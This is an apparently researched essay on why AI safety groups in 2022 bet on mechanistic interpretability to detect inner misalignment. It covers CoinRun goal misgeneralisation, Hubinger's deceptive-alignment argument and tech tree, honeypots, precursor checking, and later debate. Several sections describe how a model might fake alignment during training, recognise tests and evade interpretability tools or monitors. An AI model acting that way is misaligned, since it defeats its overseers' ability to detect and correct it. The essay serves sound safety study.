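# Interpretability as the 2022 research bet against inner misalignment

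## Inner misalignment, interpretability and the research field of 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the network scores well on some measure of performance, the training objective. The people who train a network know what they rewarded, but they cannot tell what procedure it has learned just by reading the weights, as a programmer could by reading source code.

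In 2022 several groups that worried about the dangers of advanced AI put much of their effort into interpretability research. One prominent reason was inner misalignment, in which a trained model pursues a goal other than the one its developers meant the training objective to instil. The groups hoped interpretability would let them tell whether a model that behaves well has this fault.

### The agent that ran past the coin

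The usual illustration comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

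Then the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward. The agent had learned to go right, which appears to be easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent acts incompetently in a new situation. Goal misgeneralisation can lead to much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent causes, because the agent can use its competence to pursue the wrong goal.

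Langosco and colleagues also define misgeneralisation formally. An agent has misgeneralised if, in a new environment, it earns little of the reward its designers intended, but its path is still better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, where the researchers could calculate both explanations, they found a 0.9999 probability that an agent that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had only memorised a route and got stuck from a new starting point. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun they had to infer the goal from behaviour.

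An agent that runs to the end of a level might be heading right, or it might be heading for the wall where the coin used to stand. To tell which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The critic, a second part of the training system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, had learned a different wrong target in the same training run. Its estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

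The behaviour is less obvious in a raw score than the story suggests, because the coin frequently lies on the agent's way and an agent that ignores it will still bump into it often. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a follow-up, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the altered levels, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The gap may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava, though without the baseline the 59 per cent might look like partial success.

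Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more often when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their agent, trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level, later found coins anywhere. But both the test and the fix depended on somebody thinking of moving the coin. In a system with a wider range of tasks, developers may not know which of the many things that always occurred together in training they should separate.

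### Deceptive alignment

The vocabulary for these worries comes largely from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser, and the network it trains might become one too if searching through plans is a good way to score well in training. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Outer alignment concerns the gap between what the programmers want and the objective they train on, while inner alignment concerns the gap between that training objective and the one the network has come to use.

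Strictly, the 2019 definition applies only to networks that carry out a search. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not show that their agents do this, since an agent might run right without planning. The looser sense of inner misalignment requires only a wrong goal, whatever mechanism produces it, and the CoinRun agent is an example.

Deceptive alignment occurs when a model whose goal differs from the training objective behaves well in training because it understands that it is being trained or tested. Hubinger and colleagues explain it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot makes five attempts, and training covers only the first two. If it goes to the wrong corner in either of those, the training algorithm corrects it, and it always goes to A afterward.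 If it heads for B at once, it gets there only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. A robot that knows this can best achieve its own objective by acting as the trainers want until training ends.

This requires three conditions. The model's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights. The model must understand, at least partly, that training is selecting it for a particular objective and what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of correction to go away eventually. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and in 2019 they were describing a hypothetical phenomenon.

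Deceptive alignment, if it occurred, would be much harder to notice than the fault in CoinRun. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent because it did not adjust its behaviour to being tested. A deceptively aligned model would pass any test it recognised as one, and its training score would match that of a model with the intended goal, so the training algorithm would have nothing to correct.

More varied training might not help either. Hubinger and colleagues expect that, with enough of it, a model will end up with a full representation of the training objective. The model could adopt that objective as its own goal or only know that it is what the trainers reward, and good behaviour is consistent with both.

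The difference between an aligned model and an inner-misaligned one would lie inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues considered selecting models partly by their internal workings but judged such methods out of reach, mainly because existing transparency tools were too limited. Interpretability research was an attempt to build better tools.

### The parts that researchers study

The smallest unit of a network is the neuron, which combines numbers from earlier in the network and outputs a single number, called its activation. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers that changes with every input. The language models of 2022 were mostly transformers, which also contain attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in a text, so the model can use earlier words when it processes a later one.

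A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a coin on the screen". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. Networks can apparently represent more features than they have neurons, which makes the features hard to separate. A circuit is a part of the network, including its connections, that carries out an identifiable computation. Claims about circuits are causal, for example that activity in one neuron activates another through the connection between them.

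Two tools, probes and ablations, recur throughout the literature. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict one property. An ablation replaces part of the network's activity, for example with zeros or an average, to test whether behaviour changes. The CoinRun agent can illustrate the difference. If a probe could recover the coin's position from the agent's activations, that would show that the information is present. If an ablation then erased that information and the agent moved exactly as before, that would show that the agent wasn't using it to choose its moves.

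Newcomers to the field in 2022 had no textbook. In 2024, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* still described the accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists.

### Who was doing the work

By late 2022, at least five organisations had people working on interpretability, according to Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*: Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which build large AI models, and Redwood Research and Conjecture, two younger groups focused on alignment. A number of academics and independent researchers also worked on it. Conjecture describes a surge of interest over the previous two or three years, mostly outside universities, and reports that most researchers valued the work mainly for its use in AI safety. Conjecture was describing its own field and was hiring at the time, though people from several of the other organisations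 commented on the text.

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), is the most useful overview of the wider field. It lists 24 groups and research agendas, with the problem each was trying to solve, its approach and its size. Larsen wrote most of it, and it took about 75 hours. He and Lifland warn that they expect some of it to be wrong. A month later, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) counted researchers using staff pages, LinkedIn, publications and conversations with employees. The table compares the two sources for the five organisations. The question marks are Larsen and Lifland's.

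| Organisation | Target problem on the map | Staff on the map | McAleese's count of safety researchers (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outer alignment of language models (?) | About 35 technical staff (?) | 15 (5–40) |
| Conjecture | Inner alignment | About 20 | 10 (5–20) |
| Redwood Research | Inner alignment (?) | 12–15 research staff | 12 (10–20) |
| DeepMind | Many, including goal misgeneralisation | About 20–25 on alignment teams | 20 (5–60) |
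| OpenAI | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 30 alignment researchers | 20 (5–50) |

Interpretability appears in the approach summaries of only three of the 24 entries: Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood. Of these, only Conjecture and Redwood are listed as targeting inner alignment, and Redwood's listing has a question mark. Very few organisations, then, had a stated programme of using interpretability to catch inner misalignment. Conjecture's was perhaps the most literal version, as its researchers were training a language model to play chess and using interpretability tools to look for a mesa-optimiser inside it. Larsen remarks that nobody had yet found a real one.

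Groups beyond those three entries shared the motive. The Alignment Research Center, a group of three led by Paul Christiano, was working on how to get a model to report what it actually believes, which Larsen and Lifland regard as a very strong form of interpretability. Other groups took different approaches to similar problems. David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, which took part in the CoinRun study, collected examples of goal misgeneralisation. Another project aimed to have models reason in written English so that an overseer could check the text for deception.

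Training programmes brought in newcomers. In January 2022 Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure ran a three-week bootcamp in Berkeley that taught general machine learning engineering. Their *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* offered about 20 places and covered all expenses. MATS, a joint project of two existential-risk initiatives at Stanford and Berkeley, paired newcomers with established researchers. Its winter cohort had six weeks of part-time training and then eight weeks of full-time research, with one or two hours of a mentor's time each week. Conjecture was among the supporters of MATS, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave it money.

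Redwood Research first ran REMIX, the programme devoted to interpretability, in the winter of 2022–23. Participants spent a month on coordinated work to explain transformer behaviour, using a new Redwood method called causal scrubbing to check their explanations. Redwood expected to take 30 to 50 people. McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood add up to 37 safety researchers, so the programme might have roughly doubled that workforce for a month, although the added people would have been beginners.

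### How large a share of the field

McAleese's total is 277 technical safety researchers, which he rounds to 300. The 37 at the three interpretability groups are about 13 per cent of the 277. The map lists nearly 70 people at those groups, out of perhaps 230 to 250 across all the entries that give a number, or between a quarter and a third. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic, where McAleese has 15 people and the map has 35.

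Neither percentage measures interpretability directly. Both count everyone at the three groups, although Anthropic also worked on making language models helpful and harmless, and Redwood also trained models against deliberately difficult examples. Both also leave out interpretability researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and the universities. Interpretability was probably a minority of the field and one of its largest single agendas. Adam Gleave, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research, saw only a few large-scale agendas, mostly interpretability and training on human feedback, and many tiny projects.

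The total is equally uncertain. McAleese gives a range of 99 to 558. Other estimates from 2022 put the number of technical researchers at about 100, about 150, or between 100 and 200, and McAleese suggests that "around 100" is the safer order of magnitude. His largest entry, 80 people, is a catch-all category of independents, students and others. He recounted it by hand after a reader pointed out that some of them were already counted under their employers.

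His later recount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), counts about 600 technical researchers and lists interpretability among the three largest categories. Seven of the ten organisations in that category started after 2022. Of the three groups that had named interpretability on the 2022 map, only Anthropic is still in the category. Redwood is now listed under AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, and Conjecture under miscellaneous research.

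### The aim and the prospects

Arguments about the bet often conflate two questions. The first is whether detecting hidden goals was the right aim, which depends on how likely inner misalignment is, whether behavioural tests would miss it, and what developers could do once they had found it. The second is whether the results available in 2022 gave reason to expect that interpretability would achieve that aim. A person can answer yes to the first and no to the second. Larsen, for example, treated deception as a central problem but doubted that Anthropic's approach would scale to the most capable systems. A person can also reject the aim and support the research for its other uses.

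Somebody deciding in 2022 where to work or what to fund had the theoretical arguments, demonstrations such as CoinRun, and a small number of explained mechanisms, mostly in small models. The experiments in which one team plants a hidden goal in a model and other teams try to find it came later. Those experiments are evidence about whether the tools came to work, but whether the choice was reasonable depends on what people could have known when they made it.

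## The case that only a look inside could reveal a deceptive model

If behavioural tests cannot distinguish a deceptively aligned model from an aligned one, developers need a way to examine a model's internals. They need it before anyone trains a model capable of such deception, because without it they could not know whether they already had a deceptive model.

Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 learned optimisation paper, made this argument at length in 2022 in a talk at Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS. He published an edited transcript in August as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Two months earlier, he had set out what the tools would need to do in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He wrote there that developers who cannot watch how a model's internal structure changes with training have to get that structure right on the first try, and he doubted that people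 get much right that way.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in 10 million. A million independent random tests would have a 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5 per cent, chance of catching the fault. Developers would need about 30 million tests for a 95 per cent chance. If the model then handles 10 million requests a day, it will misbehave about once a day.

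That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If it instead recognises nine in ten of the tests that would have triggered the fault, and behaves well on those, the chance of catching it falls to about 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the chance is zero, however many tests the developers run.

Developers can target their tests by building honeypots, which are staged situations where a model appears to have a safe opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects honeypots to expose some early deceptive models and thinks developers should use them, partly because researchers could then study a real example. But he expects honeypots to stop working as models get better at telling staged opportunities from real ones.

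Hubinger worries more about what developers would do after catching a deceptive model. Retraining could make the model honest, or it could make the model more careful about when to misbehave. He guesses it would do the second, because that is a much smaller change to a model that already has everything it needs to deceive. If he is right, a clean record after retraining is weaker evidence of honesty than the same record before it.

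### Why training might produce such a model

This matters much less if deceptive models are very unlikely to arise, but Hubinger argues that they are the default outcome. He assumes training so varied that a model can score well only if it fully understands what its trainers want, then compares three kinds of model that would all score perfectly.

He borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to require. Blaise Pascal, who represents the deceptive model, would rather be doing mathematics but follows it to the letter to stay out of hell.

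When several models score equally well, which one training would find depends on how it selects among them. Hubinger says researchers understand this process poorly, so he makes the argument twice, under different assumptions about this process.

Suppose first that the outcome depends heavily on the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, the model picks up rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as going right in CoinRun. To get a Christ, training would have to perfect those stand-ins before the model learned much about the training process. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because most of the early gains come from understanding the world better. To get a Luther, training would have to specify exactly whose wishes the model should follow, which is hard to do with a simple rule. For example, a duckling that identifies its mother as the first thing it sees will get it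 wrong if a person raised it.

To produce a deceptive model, training only has to turn one of the model's rough goals into a long-term one. A model whose long-term goal is to collect gold coins, and which understands training, will do what training rewards for now and score as well as its understanding allows. Training then puts little further pressure on the goal, because almost any other long-term goal would earn the same score.

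If training always converges on roughly the simplest solution that fits the data, deceptive models also do well. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while an aligned model has to contain either the trainers' goal or a reliable way of finding it. The deceptive model is slower, because it has to work out each time that doing what its trainers want serves its own goal. Developers could in principle favour models that compute less, but Hubinger doubts that they will. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new data.

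The experiments Hubinger cites concern how networks generalise, and none of his evidence comes from a deceptive model. His three types of model are idealisations, and he expects real models to be messier. He also does not know how strongly training favours deception. He measures this in bits, meaning the amount of extra selection developers would need to apply to get a good model instead. He suggests that something like combining several models might close a gap of 10 bits, but that a gap of 10,000 bits might require developers to rebuild the training process.

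What he does conclude is that the remedy cannot be purely behavioural, since his argument already assumes highly varied training.

### Hubinger's eight levels

The tech tree is a list of eight things that interpretability tools might be able to do, arranged by difficulty and by which depend on others. It relies on a distinction between best-case and worst-case claims. A best-case claim is about a part of the model that researchers have picked out, such as what a particular attention head does. A worst-case claim covers the whole model, for example that no part of it plans to deceive. Researchers can make progress on best-case claims by starting with whatever is easiest to understand. For a worst-case claim, they also have to understand everything they did not pick, and they may have no input that would activate the dangerous part.

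Hubinger also separates tools by their relation to training. Some inspect the finished model, and others explain how training produced it. The most demanding kind remain accurate even when developers train the model on the tools' output. Suppose a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers penalise the model whenever they get that report. The model will stop caring about coins if the tool is robust, but otherwise it may go on caring about them in a form the tool no longer detects.

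The table arranges the eight levels along these lines, with Hubinger's numbering.

| What the tools can do | Parts of a model | A whole model that is not deceptive | A whole model, even a deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the trained model | 1 | 4 | Included in 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Stay accurate when developers train on their output | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Levels 1 to 3 concern the parts of a model. At level 1, researchers can take most trained models and explain most of their important parts. Hubinger saw scale as the only obstacle. More researchers using existing techniques might manage it for a single important model, but doing it quickly for any model would require a lot of automation. He considered level 1 the most tractable level and a foundation for all the others.

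But he concedes that level 1 does not guarantee that researchers will find deception. The deception might be in the parts they do not understand, or in how the parts they do understand interact. If they found it by luck and changed the training to avoid it, they would have no reason to believe it was gone rather than merely undetectable.

Level 2 adds an account of why the parts developed. Hubinger could cite some recent progress, such as the discovery that language models acquire certain pattern-copying attention heads at a distinct moment in training. He described progress on level 3 as "essentially nonexistent". He thought level 3 would probably require level 2 first, since a researcher who knows why training changed a weight can judge whether the change made the model more transparent or exploited a flaw in the tool.

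**Whole models that are not deceptive (levels 4 to 6).** Level 4 tools could reliably show whether a model has learned a given fact, or whether it contains an optimiser anywhere. They would only have to work on the sorts of model that normal training produces. Hubinger recommends auditing games as a way to make progress. In these games, one researcher plants a flaw in a network and another tries to find it. Level 5 tools would let developers see a wrong goal develop and understand what in training caused it. At level 6, developers could also train the fault away and trust the result. Hubinger would then start to think that solving alignment was within reach.

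**Deceptive models (levels 7 and 8).** Level 7 tools would detect deception even in a model that was trying to evade them. Hubinger gives no separate level to inspecting a finished deceptive model because he suspects it is as hard as level 7. He thinks the only realistic way to catch such a model may be to understand its training well enough to see it planning its evasion. With level 8 tools, developers could also remove the deception. They would still have to decide what kind of model they wanted, but they could be sure of getting it.

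Hubinger points out that the tools at levels 4 and 5 work only if the model is not deceptive, and developers with nothing better cannot tell whether it is. They would not know whether to trust a result that showed no problems. On his account, five of the eight levels would therefore leave open whether the model is deceptive.

### Precursor checking

To avoid the hardest levels, Hubinger proposes finding something a model must have before it can become deceptive, and preventing the model from developing it. He calls this precursor checking. The obvious candidate is long-range planning, which corresponds to the first of the 2019 paper's conditions for deception. A model that plans only a short way ahead should not become deceptive. Developers with level 6 tools could enforce a short planning horizon throughout training, so they would never have to search for deception in a model that was hiding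 it.

If a model can become deceptive without the precursor, checking for the precursor will miss it. Hubinger describes how this could happen even when the precursor is a long planning horizon. A short-sighted model might cooperate with later versions of itself, and together they would act much like a model with long-range plans.

Developers would also have to start checking early and keep checking, because Level 6 tools are reliable only on models that are not yet deceptive. A questioner at the 2022 talk compared deception to cockroaches under the furniture and asked whether one would have to see 100 per cent of the room. Hubinger said no, as long as developers use the tools while the model has only its rough early goals and nothing in it is trying to hide. They could then correct those goals before deception developed. Tools that could be fooled would still be good enough if training never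 happened to find a way to fool them.

This makes the case for interpretability more plausible, because it replaces a search for hidden plans with an easier task. It also makes the case more conditional, because Level 6 still requires worst-case claims and tools that keep working through training. In 2022 nobody had such tools, even for individual parts of a model.

### Does the argument show that interpretability is necessary?

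The argument gives good reason to think that behavioural tests are insufficient against a capable deceptive model. The further steps to the conclusion that developers need interpretability are weaker.

A dangerous model must behave differently from a safe one on at least some inputs. A reader commenting on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published in May 2025, observed that if two models gave the same safe result on every possible input, there would be no problem to solve. But developers cannot try every input, and the model may recognise the ones they do try as tests. Better behavioural tests can reduce this difficulty, though they cannot remove it. Nanda suggests, for example, questioning many copies of a model separately and looking for inconsistencies.

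Hubinger's conclusion also allows for remedies other than interpretability. He argues for some influence on training that is not just behavioural. A preference for faster models would qualify, but he rejects it because he expects it to make models worse. If training turned out to favour deception only weakly, his suggestion of combining several models might suffice without anyone looking inside them.

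Developers might also do without detection. Another reader of Nanda's essay, who works on AI control, says that researchers in that field usually assume no one can tell from a model's answers or its internals whether it is deceptive, and rely on limiting what the model can do. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) goes further, arguing that whatever people want interpretability for, they could probably do better without it, and that this is especially true of countering deceptive alignment.

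Nanda makes the objection that bears most directly on this argument. He says he used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and the only one. He now calls this reasoning an "isolated demand for rigor" because it applies a standard of near-certainty to behavioural tests, which fail it, but not to interpretability. He does not expect either to offer high reliability, such as a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, against a system far more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that the best current tools make errors, which would limit confidence even if models did not try to hide anything.

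Nanda seems right that a method can examine the place where the difference lies and still not find it. But the 2022 bet can still be sound even if looking inside is not the only way to reveal a deceptive model. If an internal check had a 30 per cent chance of exposing the model that misbehaves on one input in 10 million, random testing would need about 3.6 million tests to match it if the model recognised none of them as tests, and could never match it if the model recognised them all. Even a mediocre internal check could be well worth having, as long as it does not fail in the same cases as the behavioural tests. Nanda himself values interpretability as a source of evidence that is less correlated with the evidence from other methods.

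### Could a model hide its thoughts?

That evidence is less independent if a deceptive model can mislead the internal tools as well. Nanda states the intuition in favour of interpretability, which is that a model can easily say what its overseers want to hear, but faking the computations behind its answers would be much harder.

Early advocates also argued for interpretability on grounds other than deception. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, thought auditing a model before release would let developers discard it if it had learned something dangerous, and try again. Hubinger reported this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), with the qualification that auditing would help as long as the model was not actively deceiving the tools. On that account, auditing was a good answer to goals like the CoinRun agent's but not to deceptive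 alignment.

By 2022 Hubinger thought it would be extremely difficult to build any tool that would work on a deceptive model. He compares the problem to lie detection, and guesses that people could probably learn to think in ways that would beat any lie detector present neuroscience could produce, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers have far better access to a network's neurons than to a person's, but a model may also have more control over its own thinking than a person does. He adds that a model would not necessarily need to understand its own weights in detail to beat interpretability tools, and that developers could hardly keep a large language model's training data from revealing that such tools exist.

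Training itself can also make an interpretability tool fail, if developers train on the tool's output. Training has direct access to the weights and uses far more computing power than the model has when running. Hubinger still guesses that it is easier to guard against than a deceptive model, because it proceeds by small local steps that researchers may learn to follow, while a deceptive model might be as intelligent as they are. This is why he puts level 6 below level 7, and why precursor checking appeals to him.

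One argument for interpretability applies even if hiding is possible. A reader of Nanda's essay noted that companies work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly and safe. Models in academic experiments have usually had much less of this training, so asking them about their goals may work better in the laboratory than on a commercial product. If nobody trains a model's internals to look good, they may remain more reliable evidence of its goals than its answers. That would favour interpretability as long as developers don't train on what the tools report.

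### Who holds the position now

The most prominent recent defence comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compares questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from the answer, but you could not rely on it. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, which would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power.

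Amodei's answer to the danger of training against interpretability tools is to keep them separate from training. Machine learning researchers set aside a test set, data that the model never trains on, so that they can measure its performance accurately. Amodei thinks interpretability should play the same part for alignment. In his view, developers should be very hesitant to train an important model on what the tools report. They should also avoid consulting the results too often when they adjust the training, since each adjustment passes on a little information about the test. This would avoid the need for Hubinger's level 3, but it would also give up one of the main things Hubinger hoped the tools would eventually do, helping to shape the model.

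Amodei shares Hubinger's concern that the tools must come first. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That is a lower standard than the worst-case claim that no part of a model plans to deceive.

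He also says that interpretability is not the only way to reduce the risk. Nanda originally wrote his essay to argue against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, and he added a correction when he saw that Amodei had not explicitly said so. The two still disagree about how reliable the tools can become.

Nanda's own research has since moved further from the 2022 hope. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can test on present-day models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he says he still wants to use interpretability to show people whether they should be concerned about the models they have. He also says he has become "a big convert to probes", which he calls simple and boring but effective.

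## The case for interpretability as basic research with many uses

Supporters of interpretability also had reasons that would hold even if it never exposed a deceptive model. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (March 2022), Nanda, who then worked at Anthropic, listed 19 arguments he had heard for the research. A theory of impact is an account of how work would lead to a desired result, in this case a lower risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Only one of the 19 is specifically about auditing a model for deception.

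### Nanda's nineteen reasons

Nanda did not sort his list, and several entries overlap. The table groups the reasons by how people would use the research. The number after each reason is its rank according to a small discussion group that Nanda ran.

| Use | Reasons, with their place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Learning how networks behave | Helping other alignment research (1); finding evidence for or against predicted dangers such as inner misalignment (4); predicting future systems (7); forecasting sudden changes (11) |
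| Checking a finished model | Auditing for deception (2); auditing in general (3) |
| Shaping or supervising training | Checking each stage when AI systems help to train their successors (5); catching misalignment early in training (6); rewarding a model for the right reasons as well as the right answers (8); getting a model to report what it knows (10); putting the tools into the training objective (13) |
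| Changing how people and institutions act | Norms for checking models before release (12); a research field that understands failures better (14); a field that notices how little it understands (16); regulation (18); trust between rival developers (19) |
| Other | Having aligned AI systems use the tools on more powerful ones (9); the view that understanding AI needs no further justification (15); learning from a model instead of deploying it (17) |

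The group put helping other alignment research first among interpretability's uses. A researcher who can see why a model gave a bad answer learns more than one who sees only the answer, so work on fixing such answers should go faster. This doesn't require a complete explanation of the model, and neither does predicting what larger systems will do. For example, pattern-copying attention heads appear at a distinct moment in training, which shows that a model can gain an ability suddenly. More findings of this kind might help researchers make such predictions.

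Some of the reasons concern the habits of people who build AI. Nanda took one from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which reports Olah's comparison with bridge building. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may see nothing worrying about a bigger pile. After watching an engineer analyse a structure, they will notice when nobody has done such an analysis.

The ranking is weak evidence of what researchers believed. Participants scored each reason out of ten, and Nanda calls the scores very off-the-cuff. He warns readers not to take them seriously or expect the participants to stand by them. Auditing in general was also the most controversial of the highly rated reasons.

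Nanda considered auditing for deception a much lower bar than a full audit, because researchers might manage it by identifying circuits in random parts of a model. He saw it as a use for interpretability if the research turned out harder than he hoped. Hubinger, by contrast, put reliable detection of deception near the top of his tech tree. The two views are compatible because researchers could reject a model after finding one deceptive circuit, but would need to establish a worst-case claim to clear it.

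### How separate are the reasons?

The length of this list offers less insurance than it seems to, because many of the uses would fail together. At least eight of them, including regulation, release norms and trust between developers, assume that people can tell from a model's internals whether it is aligned. If they can't, regulators can't require such a check and developers can't use one to reassure their rivals. The reasons that would still hold are mostly the cultural ones and those about learning how networks behave.

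Some uses may also interfere with each other. Nanda was keen on auditing finished models and doubted that a tool would keep working if it were used in training, while others in the discussion held the reverse view. Nanda reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. He wrote that if aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that evaded their tools.

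The opposing view was that a model might learn to avoid deceptive thoughts in the moment by scheming only occasionally and otherwise acting on conclusions it had stored earlier. On this view, interpretability tools would be more useful during training, where they might prevent a model from becoming deceptive at all. A sophisticated deceiver could evade the tools, but the argument was that training could produce one only by first producing an unsophisticated deceiver, which the tools would detect.

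Both arguments are plausible, but if developers act on the second, training may teach the model to evade the tools, which may make them unreliable for the use described in the first. The benefits on the list therefore cannot simply be added together.

### Starting before the tools work

A research programme can be worth starting even if it will probably fail, because people can expand it if it goes well and abandon it if it doesn't. If the work takes a long time, those who wait for proof that they need it may start too late. Anthropic argues more generally in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it is prudent to do foundational work before much more powerful systems exist.

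Sceptics also have some reason to accept this case. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford considers the view that AI developers should improve models now and leave deeper analysis for later. He says this view may be reasonable, but that if he held it, he would hope someone else was willing to take the opposite one.

Suppose a funder can pay for 200 researcher-years over the next decade (all numbers here are invented). Ordinary safety research would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points per researcher-year, or 0.20 points in all. Interpretability would need all 200 researcher-years and would have a 5 per cent chance of producing reliable tools, which would lower the risk by 3 points. Its expected reduction is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points, so the funder should choose the ordinary research.

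Now suppose the funder can review the programme after 40 researcher-years. In 75 per cent of cases the review correctly shows that the approach is hopeless, and the funder moves the other 160 researcher-years to ordinary research, where they are worth 0.16 points. The expected value of starting with interpretability rises to 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.27 points, which makes it the better choice even though it still fails 19 times out of 20. Starting halfway through the decade would not offer the same option, because the programme could not finish in time.

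This result depends on the early review. If researchers cannot tell a hopeless approach from a slow one, or can tell but will not stop, the value falls back to 0.15 points. If the chance of success is 1 per cent instead of 5, the programme is worth only 0.15 points even with the review, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2022 could have told a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one.

Benefits to other research could make up for the lack of a review. Suppose the funder never stops the programme, but each researcher-year of interpretability helps other alignment research a quarter as much as a year of ordinary research would. That adds 0.05 points, making the two choices equal at 0.20. Nanda's top-ranked reason supports the bet in this way, because the more interpretability helps other research, the less the bet's value depends on the long shot succeeding. The illustration leaves out possible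 harms, such as discoveries that help developers build more capable systems sooner.

### Olah's high-risk, high-reward bet

In its March 2023 statement, Anthropic calls interpretability a "big, risky bet" within a portfolio of research. It kept the portfolio broad because it did not know how hard AI safety would be. Existing techniques might already be nearly sufficient, safety might take a major scientific effort, or the problem might have no solution. If a model passed even very hard tests, that could be a sign of the best case or one of the worst. Anthropic thought researchers could use interpretability to distinguish these cases, though with great difficulty, and almost certainly could not do so with other approaches.

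When a reader asked Anthropic what it was doing about the worst cases, Olah described interpretability as a "high-risk, high-reward bet" that might well not succeed in time to matter. If it did succeed, he said, it would be a powerful way to find out that the situation was bad and to give the rest of the world compelling evidence of that. He said the company collectively gave the different scenarios close to equal odds, with no real empirical evidence to favour any of them.

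Olah is candid in his answer about the odds of success, but the benefit he describes is detecting danger. Anthropic expected a better understanding of networks to make a wider range of safety tools possible, and it said it would change direction if other work looked more promising. But it singled out recognising a deceptively aligned model as one of the most valuable uses.

### The trouble with a long list

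A supporter with 19 reasons for interpretability research never has to concede the argument. If the tools don't detect deception, they may still help with forecasting, and if that fails too, the supporter can cite the research's effect on the field's culture. In one entry on his list, Nanda questions whether research into how AI systems work needs a theory of impact at all, and no experiment could count against that position. The reason that sounds most urgent can also attract money and recruits to work that mostly serves the others.

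This objection has some merit. The successes Anthropic cited in 2023 were explanations of parts of image models and small language models, which are far from an audit for deception. Such a gap is normal in early research, and Anthropic did not hide it. But a donor who cared only about deception would have needed to consider the gap separately from the general case for understanding networks.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacks most of the reasons on Nanda's list. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that early science rarely has a single fixed purpose. He thought Segerie's approach was the wrong way to judge new research, since a breakthrough creates possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, and that people can only tell whether a direction is promising by examining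 its actual difficulties.

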